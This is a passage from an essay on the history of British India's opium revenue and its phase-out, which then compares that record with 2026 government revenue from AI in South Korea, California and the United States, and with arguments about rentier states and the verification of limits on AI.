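The export figures for the first three years include sales for China. After those years, opium supplied between 3 and 4 per cent of gross revenue.

### The remaining trade

The Government of India kept its limit of 13,200 chests a year on exports to countries other than China. Revenue from these exports still doubled between 1914–15 and 1918–19 because the price rose. From 1915 the government sold more and more of this opium under direct contracts with other governments, including those of Hong Kong, the Dutch East Indies, the Straits Settlements (Singapore, Penang and Malacca) and Siam, which took 1,700 chests a year. By 1921 only 705 chests went through the Calcutta auctions. Dixon argued that the contracts made each buying government publicly responsible for limiting its imports to legitimate needs.

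Inside India, the government raised the price of excise opium steeply. In Madras it went from 28 rupees a seer in 1911–12 to 60 in 1921. Licensed consumption fell by 10 per cent between 1911–12 and 1919–20, while revenue grew by 66 per cent. Revenue per chest, which held about 123 pounds of opium, rose from £121 to £224 over the same period.

These figures do not support Haq's claim that the Government of India made up for its lost exports by selling more opium to Indians. It sold slightly less at a much higher price, and the extra £670,000 a year replaced about a fifth of the £3 million that Morley had expected India to lose. The claim has more support in the years just before. The factory's output of excise chests averaged about 7,200 a year in the five years to 1909–10 and 9,000 in the next five.

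Dixon wrote that Indians consumed 26 grains of opium a head in 1920, slightly less than the 27 grains the Royal Commission had found. His figures imply that consumption had first risen, to about 29 grains in 1911–12. They exclude smuggled opium, and higher prices would have encouraged smuggling.

Much of the excise opium came from stocks meant for China. The princely states had 60,000 chests of Malwa opium left when exports to China ended. Over the seven years to 1918–19, the Government of India bought the equivalent of nearly 50,000 excise chests from these states, or 86 per cent of what Indians legally consumed in that time. Consumption did not rise, so the Malwa opium mostly replaced opium that growers in British India would otherwise have supplied.

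### Shanghai and The Hague

In 1909, the United States suggested a meeting on opium, and delegates from several governments met in Shanghai as the International Opium Commission. According to Gibbon, the British wanted to use the meeting to hold China to its promised cuts, and refused to discuss the treaties that governed trade between India and China. They also fought to stop the delegates from declaring all non-medical use of opium illegitimate.

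They largely succeeded. The first resolution recognised China's sincerity and progress, and the second called on governments to suppress opium smoking gradually in their own territories. Most Indian users ate opium rather than smoking it, so the second resolution hardly affected excise sales outside Burma.

The Americans then proposed a conference to draw up a treaty, and the conference opened at The Hague in December 1911. India argued there mainly that prohibiting opium eating was impossible and that any attempt would have "the most serious consequences". It relied on the Royal Commission of 1895. *Opium-Eating*, an article from the United Nations drugs office, reproduces the argument.

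Under the Hague convention of 1912, governments had to control the production and distribution of raw opium, stop exporting it to countries that banned it, and respect the limits of countries that restricted it. They also had to work towards ending opium smoking. The delegates discussed at length what counted as "legitimate use" of opium but left it undefined (Chopra and Chopra, 1955, *Quasi-medical Use of Opium in India and Its Effects*). India could therefore go on selling opium to its own people and to any government that would take it.

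The convention was much stricter about morphine and cocaine, which governments had to confine to medical and legitimate purposes. Dixon credits pressure from India for their inclusion. Those clauses had little effect on India, since it made no cocaine and only small amounts of morphine, as a by-product at the Ghazipur factory. He called the convention "a complete vindication of Indian policy", but this is less impressive because India had worked hard to shape the terms.

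The First World War delayed the convention until the peace treaties made ratifying it part of the settlement. Turkey, a major exporter, had refused to sign. Persia had signed but would not promise to keep its opium out of countries that banned it.

### Revenue or regulation

Gibbon argues that British officials at Shanghai were defending a system of regulation as well as an income. The British had built up this system of licences, limits on possession and high prices over more than a century, and believed it suited Indian habits. They expected prohibition to fail and feared it would cause unrest.

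His example is a letter of February 1910 from J. B. Wingate, the Collector of Rangoon, answering questions about reforms after Shanghai. Wingate thought the delegates knew and cared little about India. He opposed prohibition and feared that a higher price would help the smugglers who already supplied Burma, but he did not mention revenue among his objections. He was willing to have government officials sell opium directly to consumers, a plan London had recently rejected for fear of criticism in Britain.

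One district officer's letter cannot show what motivated the finance officials in Calcutta, who constantly wrote about revenue when they discussed the Chinese proposals. But the sums involved also make a purely financial explanation less likely. Gibbon cites the historian Marc Jason Gilbert, who argues that sales of opium and other intoxicants to Indians underpinned British rule well into the twentieth century. Excise opium brought in only 1.3 per cent of gross revenue in 1918–19, so Gilbert's argument must depend mainly on the other intoxicants.

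Revenue and temperance are hard to separate as motives because the same measures usually served both. In 1813 the Company had declared that it wanted the maximum revenue from the minimum consumption, which a high price could achieve. An official who cared only about money and one who cared only about temperance would both have raised the price until smuggling became a problem.

Under the ban on opium for ethnic Burmans, 14,600 existing users in Lower Burma registered so they could keep buying it legally. Smuggling grew, and in 1902 officials opened more shops and added 20,000 names to the register. By 1904–05 legal sales had risen from about 51,000 pounds of opium to 144,000, and receipts had risen from 2 million rupees to 4.6 million.

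This retreat was profitable, and the government's explanation that legal opium had merely replaced smuggled opium was convenient. But the same reform ended the auctioning of shop licences, and officials later let the register shrink to 5,405 names. A government interested only in revenue would have had little reason to do this. The officials' fear of smuggling was probably sincere and based on experience, but they also had little reason to question it because it supported a profitable policy.

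Indian critics questioned opium policy more often in the 1920s. Gandhi and the poet Rabindranath Tagore signed a petition asking an international conference at Geneva to limit opium to medical and scientific use. Chopra and Chopra report that in 1925 the Council of State, the upper house of the Indian legislature, refused to recommend limiting opium to medicinal use. The government told the council that financial considerations did not influence opium policy and that temperance was the right approach.

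The government had a stronger objection to the American version of the same proposal, which would have required a prescription from a doctor with European or equivalent qualifications. India had few such doctors, and the rule would have excluded practitioners of Indian medicine. The government gave much the same answer when the United States asked again in 1944. In November 1946 the government decided to ban opium smoking, except by existing addicts with medical certificates. Independent India went further and adopted a policy of ending all non-medical supplies within ten years, according to its parliament's Lok Sabha Estimates Committee (1960).

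### Singapore's opium budget

Some of India's customers depended on opium far more than India ever had. According to Kim's *The Sticky Problem of Opium Revenue* (2020), opium supplied 55 per cent of Singapore's revenue in the early 1920s, more than three times its share of Indian revenue in the 1880s. Until 1909 the colonial government held auctions at which private syndicates bid for the right to sell opium, and then it took over the business. Most of the smokers were Chinese migrants, whose labour supported the tin mines and plantations of the Malay Peninsula.

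Britain shared in the opium revenue. In 1914 the Straits Settlements contributed more to imperial defence than any other Crown colony, and Kim reports that over half of that contribution came from opium. Goto-Shibata (2006), in *Empire on the Cheap*, quotes a complaint that the share was 40 to 50 per cent and that Britain was drawing revenue from "a tainted source".

Officials considered taxes on tobacco, alcohol, kerosene, estates and migrants' remittances. One administrator calculated that a poll tax on Chinese migrants would have to be 10 or 15 dollars a head to match the opium revenue. A representative of the Singapore Chamber of Commerce said an income tax was fifty or a hundred years ahead of its time and would drive business away.

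In 1925 Arthur Pountney, the colony's financial adviser, proposed instead to build up a fund whose interest would eventually replace the opium revenue. The government put 30 million Straits dollars into this Opium Revenue Replacement Reserve Fund and planned to add a tenth of the colony's revenue each year. Pountney expected an annual income of $2.05 million after five years and $5.9 million after twenty.

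He acknowledged that after five years the original sum could earn $1.46 million, less than a quarter of the opium revenue, which must therefore have exceeded $5.8 million. Even on his own projection, the fund would have needed at least about twenty years to replace that revenue. Some officials in London suspected that the colonies wanted to "live like rentiers upon their savings".

The fund gave Britain something to show its critics abroad, and it grew to $62 million within about ten years. But Singapore continued to sell opium until the Japanese invasion, and Britain announced a complete ban on opium smoking only in 1943, during the occupation. In 1952 the government refused to spend any of the fund, by then $55 million, on treating addicts. It moved the money to a general reserve the following year.

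### The end of other exports

The Government of India gave up its remaining opium exports after an awkward inquiry into its shipments to French Indo-China. At Geneva in 1925, governments had promised that within five years they would prevent smuggling from seriously obstructing the suppression of opium smoking. The British government then asked whether India was sending too much opium to the French colony.

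According to the answer that the India Office (1925) passed to the Colonial Office, Indo-China needed no more than about 300 chests a year if judged by Hong Kong's consumption and Chinese population, but could reasonably claim 1,500 if judged by British Malaya's. It had been taking an average of 2,217. If Britain complained to the French, they could point to Malaya.

The Government of India (1925) preferred to stop supplying everyone rather than judge how much opium each colony needed. It added that stopping would be more dignified if India acted before its customers reduced their orders, because it would then not be "merely making a virtue of necessity". Sales were already weak. That September and October, officials at Calcutta had offered 250 chests a month for Indo-China and sold five each time.

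Lord Birkenhead, the Secretary of State for India, warmly supported the idea. In a telegram in the Colonial Office papers, he wrote that it would greatly increase India's prestige and remove the main ground for criticism of its opium policy. Lord Reading, the Viceroy, announced the policy on 9 February 1926, and both houses of the Indian legislature approved it in March. Earl Winterton, the junior minister for India, told the Commons that the policy went far beyond India's treaty obligations (Hansard (1926)).

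In June the government decided to cut exports by 10 per cent a year, beginning in 1927. American delegates at Geneva had proposed almost the same timetable for colonies' imports of smoking opium. The Manawatu Standard's *Opium Traffic* (1926), a report of the announcement, says the last exports would take place in 1936. The Hong Kong Government gives 1935, which fits its own allotment better. That allotment fell by about 24 chests a year, from 220 in 1927 to 49 in 1934. At that rate, it would have been about 24 chests in 1935 and none in 1936.

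The income was small, about 2 per cent of gross revenue, and India could win considerable approval abroad by giving it up. The decision is still some evidence for Gibbon's view, because the government gave up income it could legally have kept, while it continued to defend the licensed sale of opium at home.

The strongest resistance came from the governments that bought the opium. In a memorandum, the Colonial Office warned that cuts would encourage smuggling and hoarding. When the Malayan authorities reduced supplies to the shops by 10 per cent in 1920, speculators bought up so much that poorer smokers became rowdy, and officials abandoned the cut. The Colonial Office also complained that India would be punishing Malaya just as Malaya began to save for the loss of its opium revenue.

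Leopold Amery, the Colonial Secretary, did not try to stop India. He told the colonies that they could make up any shortage from other sources, as long as they kept to their treaties and laws (Colonial Office, 1926). By July he was asking the governor of the Straits Settlements about 500 chests of Persian opium that a merchant was importing on an official certificate. In 1928 the Hong Kong Government praised India's "fine example" but thought China probably would not follow it for many years.

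### The return of poppy to China

When Winterton announced the policy in the Commons, a member asked whether anything would stop China from growing the opium that India gave up. The Speaker ruled the question out of order. China had become the world's largest opium producer again several years earlier.

China's campaign against poppy had been successful until about 1917, despite setbacks during the revolution. Opium production fell from about 35,000 tons in 1906 to 22,000 in 1908, according to estimates that Dixon cites, and continued to fall in most provinces. But the central government then lost control to regional commanders, who needed money to pay their troops. In 1918 cultivation revived considerably in five provinces. The next year, officials in Sichuan and Shaanxi let farmers grow poppy if they paid a tax, and a traveller found the crop in 30 to 50 per cent of the fields along his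 route through Sichuan.

By 1920 most of China's armies seemed to be relying on opium for money, and it generally sold for half its 1918 price. Other governments in China later relied on it too. Engelsberg Ideas reports that opium provided 40 per cent of the communist administration's revenue in Shaanxi in the early 1940s.

Dixon concluded that ending India's exports had "entirely failed to benefit China" and that the country had returned to its position at the beginning of the century. His own estimate of the new crop, about 7,000 tons, does not support the second claim, because it was a fifth of the amount in 1906. The estimate may be too low, given how cheap opium had become, and nobody could measure the crop accurately during a civil war.

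The record in China only partly supports the old argument that other growers would replace Indian opium. When India stopped its sales in 1913, Chinese officials were destroying the domestic poppy crop, so other opium did not immediately fill the gap. Poppy growing resumed when enforcement collapsed and local rulers began to profit from the crop. Continued Indian exports would not have prevented this, and would probably have lost most of their market anyway, because opium in Yunnan was selling for less than it cost to produce in India.

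The argument was more accurate about South-East Asia after 1926, where colonial governments still wanted opium to sell and Persia could supply it. In both places, the outcome depended mostly on whether the consuming country's government was trying to end the trade or relying on it for revenue. The end of Indian exports probably helped China during the few years when its officials were enforcing the ban, but did little once they stopped. It is unknown how much smokers' health improved, and some may have turned to morphine, which was also spreading in China.

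### The former opium districts

Opium may also have done lasting damage in India. Lehne's *An opium curse* (2019) compares places on either side of the administrative boundaries between poppy-growing areas and areas where the British prohibited the crop. If the soil and climate that suit poppy were themselves the cause of later poverty, places well suited to the crop should have fared worse on both sides of a boundary.

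Lehne finds that, on the side of the boundary where farmers grew opium, places better suited to poppy have lower literacy and fewer public services today. Suitability for poppy makes no difference on the other side. Lehne repeated the test with suitability for other crops and found no similar change at the boundary, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects differences in farmland.

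A possible reason, based on colonial records, is that the British administration spent less per person on health and education where farmers grew more poppy. These areas also had fewer schools and more police. Lehne concludes that officials concentrated on collecting the monopoly's profits and neglected the rest of the local economy. If so, the official figures for net opium revenue left out some of the harm the system did to India.

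The boundary comparison is stronger evidence than the colonial records, because officials may have promoted poppy in places that were already poor and badly served. The study cannot show whether individual growers lost money on the crop, as Bauer believes they did, since a household could have earned a little cash from poppy in a district without a school. Its results also may not apply to Malwa, which was outside the monopoly.

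## What the opium record suggests about governments that earn money from AI

South Korea's National Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won (about $620 billion) for 2027 on 2 December 2026, and agreed to set up a public fund for excess tax revenue from the semiconductor industry. According to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), the parties had disagreed over whether to invest the money or use it to repay debt. South Korea is the clearest case of a government with a large income from AI, because of the profits of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two Korean companies that make memory chips for AI data centres. In the United States, government income from AI is still small relative to budgets.

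### Public income from AI in 2026

Korea does not report its tax revenue from AI separately, so any estimate has to start from the corporate tax on all companies. Park (2026) reports in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* that the finance ministry expects this tax to yield 216.7 trillion won in 2027, or 26 per cent of the budget. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) gives the ministry's forecast for 2026 as 136.4 trillion won, 61 per cent more than the year before, which implies about 85 trillion for 2025. The expected rise from 2025 to 2027, about 132 trillion won, equals 16 per cent of the 2027 budget. Opium happened to supply the same share of the Government of India's gross revenue in the 1880s.

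The 16 per cent is only a rough guide to AI's share. It includes growth at other companies and chips for other uses, but leaves out the tax that the chipmakers were already paying in 2025 and the income tax on their employees' bonuses. Most of it is still a forecast. The two companies paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). That is about 4 per cent of the 274 trillion won collected in all national taxes from January to July, according to Jun's *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (2026). Payments should grow a great deal, because companies pay much of the tax the year after they earn the profit, and the ministry expected the two chipmakers' operating profits to rise sevenfold in 2026.

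| Government | Income | Amount | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Corporate tax on all companies, 2027 forecast | 216.7tn won | 26% of 825tn won |
| South Korea | Rise in that tax, 2025 to 2027 | about 132tn won | 16% |
| California | Increase in forecast tax revenue, yearly average | about $18bn | 5% of $352bn |
| California | Income tax from Anthropic's share listing | about $1bn | 0.3% |
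| United States | 25% of sales of one Nvidia chip to China | very little so far | close to zero |

California's income comes mainly from people who own technology shares or receive them as pay. The state senate's Republican fiscal office found that forecasts of tax revenue had risen by $53 billion over three years, and attributed the rise to continued strength in capital gains driven by AI (cited in Marsden 2026, *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*). The state's annual budget is $352 billion, according to a short Chinese news item (DoNews, *Anthropic IPO为加州带来10亿美元税收*). When the AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, the state received roughly $1 billion in income tax withheld from pay, according to an official estimate (cited in Sisney 2026, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*).

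Such listings may bring in less tax than legislators hope. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, points out that some employees' shares become taxable before a listing, companies let staff sell shares privately beforehand, and rich owners can borrow against their shares instead of selling.

The federal government takes a quarter of the price when Nvidia, the American chip designer, sells its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress that President Trump had first asked for 50 per cent and Huang had proposed 15. The government has licensed nearly 580,000 chips, but BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports minimal sales, because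 both Washington and Beijing control the flow. Huang valued the lost Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $25 billion, less than half of one per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year.

Trump has also said he considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia, though according to Cameron's article officials had not yet raised this with the company. Some states tax data centres instead. Since July 2026 Virginia has charged their operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it may keep up to $600 million a year. Wisconsin, by contrast, could forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028 to attract data centres.

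### Whether states would need their citizens less

Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it lives largely on income from a resource such as oil and depends little on taxing its people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that governments pay for schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI systems did most of the valuable work more cheaply than people, governments could collect their revenue from the owners of those systems, and spending on citizens would no longer bring in money. Citizens would also lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold their labour.

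Drago and Laine think this can be avoided. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which they attribute to the strong institutions it already had. They want to spread control of AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions before governments come to depend on income from AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to take part. A state needs taxpayers, but it also needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse its orders. If AI gradually replaced them, citizens could lose influence without a coup or a rogue machine. A government that held back to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind competitors that did not.

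Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did hinder democracy from about the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy will depend heavily on how much of the profit governments collect.

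Elected governments also need votes, regardless of who pays the taxes. Retired people pay little tax on wages, but few politicians dare to neglect them. The need for votes protects citizens only as long as elections decide who governs, and both works warn that this may not last.

So far, much of the public income from AI comes from taxes on people's pay. Korea expected to collect more from personal income tax than from corporate tax in 2026, partly because of bonuses in the chip industry. But relatively few people receive these bonuses, and the ministry expects corporate tax to overtake income tax in 2027. Korean legislators have also kept some control over the windfall. They cut from 30 to 20 per cent the share of the new fund's spending that the government can adjust without their approval.

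Neither work bases its argument on Indian opium. The comparisons with opium that follow are inferences from the opium record and the budgets of 2026, and none of the writers cited on AI makes them.

The history of British India supports part of the argument about rentier states. Betteridge found that the British relied on opium partly to avoid taxes that might lead Indians to ask for a say in government. But Indians had never elected the Government of India, so opium did not make it unaccountable. An unelected government choosing revenue that suits it is a different danger from the one Drago and Laine describe, in which the revenue itself weakens a government's reasons to serve its citizens.

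Lehne's study of the former opium districts raises a problem for both works. The monopoly needed the labour of more than a million growers, but the British seem to have spent less on schools and health where poppy grew best. A state can therefore need people's work and still neglect them, if the work requires no schooling and the workers have no political power. That makes citizens' voting rights look at least as important as their economic usefulness.

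### Who is harmed and who votes

Chinese smokers could not vote in Britain or India, and British voters suffered little from the trade, so members of Parliament could ignore it for years without losing their seats. Many of the people AI might harm, such as workers who lose their jobs to it, live and vote in the countries that collect the revenue. They should therefore be harder for governments to ignore than people in China were for the British.

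This protection is weaker when a government sells abroad. Korean taxpayers benefit from chips that run AI systems in many other countries, but people harmed by those systems there cannot vote in Korean elections. The British restricted opium most severely in Burma, where they saw the damage among their own subjects, but kept exporting it to China. A government with AI income might similarly restrict harmful uses at home while defending its exports.

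The American charge on H200 chips closely resembles the pass duty on Malwa opium, since both are fees that private sellers pay to export to China. But the politics differ, because critics fear the chip sales will endanger Americans. When the government made an earlier deal for 15 per cent of sales, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." The Chinese government can also refuse the chips, a freedom it did not have with opium after 1860.

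### The right time to give up the income

Britain agreed to end the opium exports only after their share of Indian revenue had been falling for decades, whereas AI revenue is rising. If governments generally wait for such income to decline before they restrict a trade, Korea is unlikely to support any limit that would reduce chip sales in the next few years. The United States would lose almost nothing now by giving up its share of Nvidia's sales. Since mid-November 2026 it has tightened its export controls, including those on data centres in third countries that Chinese customers use remotely. This suggests that income from the sales does not control American policy, but the evidence is weak because that income is close to zero.

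A sudden fall in revenue might have the opposite effect from a slow decline. When the Government of India ran a deficit in 1869, its officials urged Bengal to plant more poppy. The California Legislative Analyst's Office warns in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) that the AI boom may be a speculative bubble. According to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026), the office expects a deficit of about $15 billion in 2028–29, or $35 billion if the stock market crashes. The difference is about 6 per cent of the annual budget. A governor facing such a loss could well become more reluctant to regulate AI companies, because their recovery would restore the revenue.

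Korea has already had a similar fall, with corporate tax receipts dropping by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024 after the chip market slumped.

How well a government copes with losing a windfall depends largely on whether it has spent the money on permanent commitments. Cautious budgeting helped the Government of India through the end of the China trade. California's Legislative Analyst's Office similarly recommends that the state forecast revenue cautiously and put anything extra into reserves or debt repayment. Proposition 2, a measure on the November 2026 ballot, would let the state save more in boom years, according to CalMatters' *California has more revenue than expected thanks to AI* (2026). But in June the outgoing governor used revenue from the boom to postpone major cuts to health services, so part of the money already supports services that people rely on.

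Virginia's electricity tax has a useful limit on revenue that the opium duties lacked. Once data centre operators have paid $600 million in a year, which takes about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, the state puts any further receipts into a fund for refunds to them. Above that level, the budget gains nothing from this tax if data centres use more electricity, whereas the Government of India earned more from every additional chest of opium.

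### Rivals and inspections

Defenders of the opium trade said that if India stopped selling, other growers would supply China. Huang made a related argument to Congress, describing access to China as an opportunity for American industry to compete there. The argument is stronger for AI than it was for opium, because India lost only money when it stopped exporting opium, while a country that restricted its AI development might also fall behind its rivals in industry and military power.

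In the opium case, matching cuts by Britain and China largely answered the objection, though only while Chinese officials enforced China's cuts. Such an agreement depends on whether each side can check the other. Britain and China could do this only roughly, even though poppies grow in open fields where inspectors can see them.

Large AI data centres are also hard to hide, since they need big buildings and a lot of power. Few manufacturers make the specialised chips, and a government could number and license each one, much as the Government of India issued a numbered permit for every chest bound for China. Taxes can help governments keep track of an industry too. The pass duty gave the British a count of Malwa chests, and Virginia's tax requires a record of how much electricity each operator uses.

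It is much harder to check what a data centre computes. An inspector who finds the right number of chips does not know whether they are processing hospital records or training a more powerful AI system. Customers abroad can also use the chips remotely, which the new American controls take into account. Anyone who holds a copy of an AI model can duplicate it at almost no cost, whereas opium was used up when it was smoked. Governments could therefore probably verify a limit on new data centres more easily than they verified the poppy cuts, but they would find it harder to verify a limit on how existing ones are used.

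### Who profits from a limit

Scarcity raised the Government of India's opium income early in the phase-out, and the American charge on chips could work the same way. If Washington allowed a fifth fewer chips, a 25 per cent rise in price would keep the income from its quarter share unchanged. Chinese buyers might not pay that much, since they could turn to domestic chips or make do with older ones. Opium prices rose so far largely because Chinese officials were destroying locally grown opium at the same time.

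Korea would have a stronger financial reason to oppose limits on the use of AI, such as a cap on data centres, than limits on the supply of chips. If manufacturers had to make fewer memory chips while demand stayed high, prices would rise and Korea might lose little revenue or even gain. If governments agreed to build fewer data centres, demand for the chips would fall, and both their price and the number sold would probably drop. The Government of India never faced that combined drop during the early cuts, because the supply of opium shrank faster than people gave up smoking it.

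The timing of the loss also depends on how a government earns its money. India received a payment on each chest and had five good years before the income from China stopped. A government that owned shares in Nvidia could lose much of their value on the day investors began to expect a limit, long before sales fell. California faces a similar risk because so much of its income tax depends on share prices. If the Trump administration took a stake in Nvidia, the federal government would have more to lose from merely announcing restrictions.

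### Who would pay for the losses

In the opium debates, members of Parliament wanted neither to tax British voters nor to make poor Indians pay for ending the trade. A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. According to Yu's article, the health cuts that California postponed would fall especially on immigrants without legal status, who cannot vote. Opponents of limits on AI could truthfully say that poor people would suffer from the lost revenue, as British ministers did when they warned of higher taxes in India. Campaigners for such limits could answer this better if they first proposed another source of money.

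Korea could also lose a large part of its revenue through an agreement between two larger powers, the United States and China. The princes who taxed Malwa opium were in much the same position, but Korea would have far more influence over the terms because it is an independent country with an industry that both powers need. It would still have good grounds to ask for compensation.

Korea's new Future Fund could in principle soften the loss. The government proposed 162.3 trillion won for it, somewhat more than one year of the expected rise in corporate tax. Park describes it as a reserve for years when tax receipts weaken. But in July the president's chief of staff said the fund would also help finance large AI and semiconductor projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*. Spending on chips and AI would make Korea more dependent on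 the same industry. Lee Tae-suk, a senior economist at the Korea Development Institute, worries that the fund could give policymakers too much discretion over the money.

### Where AI differs from opium

Opium had medical uses, but it did not make Indian farms or railways more productive. AI can help people in most kinds of work, so limits on it might also reduce tax revenue from many other industries. A government could therefore lose more than its direct income from chips or AI companies. Because AI is so widely useful, a government may also have good reasons to refuse a limit that are unrelated to its own revenue. That will make officials' motives even harder to judge than they were in the opium case.

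AI might also reduce the other taxes that governments would need to replace their revenue from AI. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, of which 50 comes from taxes on wages and 10 from AI. If AI displaces enough workers to cut wage taxes to 40, and revenue from AI doubles to 20, the total is still 100 but AI's share has risen from 10 per cent to 20. Opium did not reduce revenue from the land tax in this way.

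The greatest difference between opium and AI is that AI can do some of the state's own work. Opium helped pay the Government of India's clerks, police and soldiers but could not replace them, and the revolt of 1857 showed how much the British depended on Indian soldiers. A government that used AI to assess taxes, decide benefit claims and direct its police could come to depend on it even if it earned nothing from the companies that made it. It would then have to rehire and train people before it could stop using AI. Budget shares cannot measure this kind of dependence, and the opium record offers almost no guidance on it.

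Even on revenue, the opium case alone proves little, because several possible causes of Britain's decision came close together. We cannot tell how long Britain would have kept the trade if the income had stayed high. The Russian government did not wait for its income to decline before it banned the sale of vodka in 1914, when its vodka monopoly supplied about a quarter of its revenue, though the ban came at the start of a world war. To find out how long revenue usually delays such decisions, researchers would have to compare many governments that depended to different degrees on tobacco, alcohol, oil or gambling, including those that never gave up the money.
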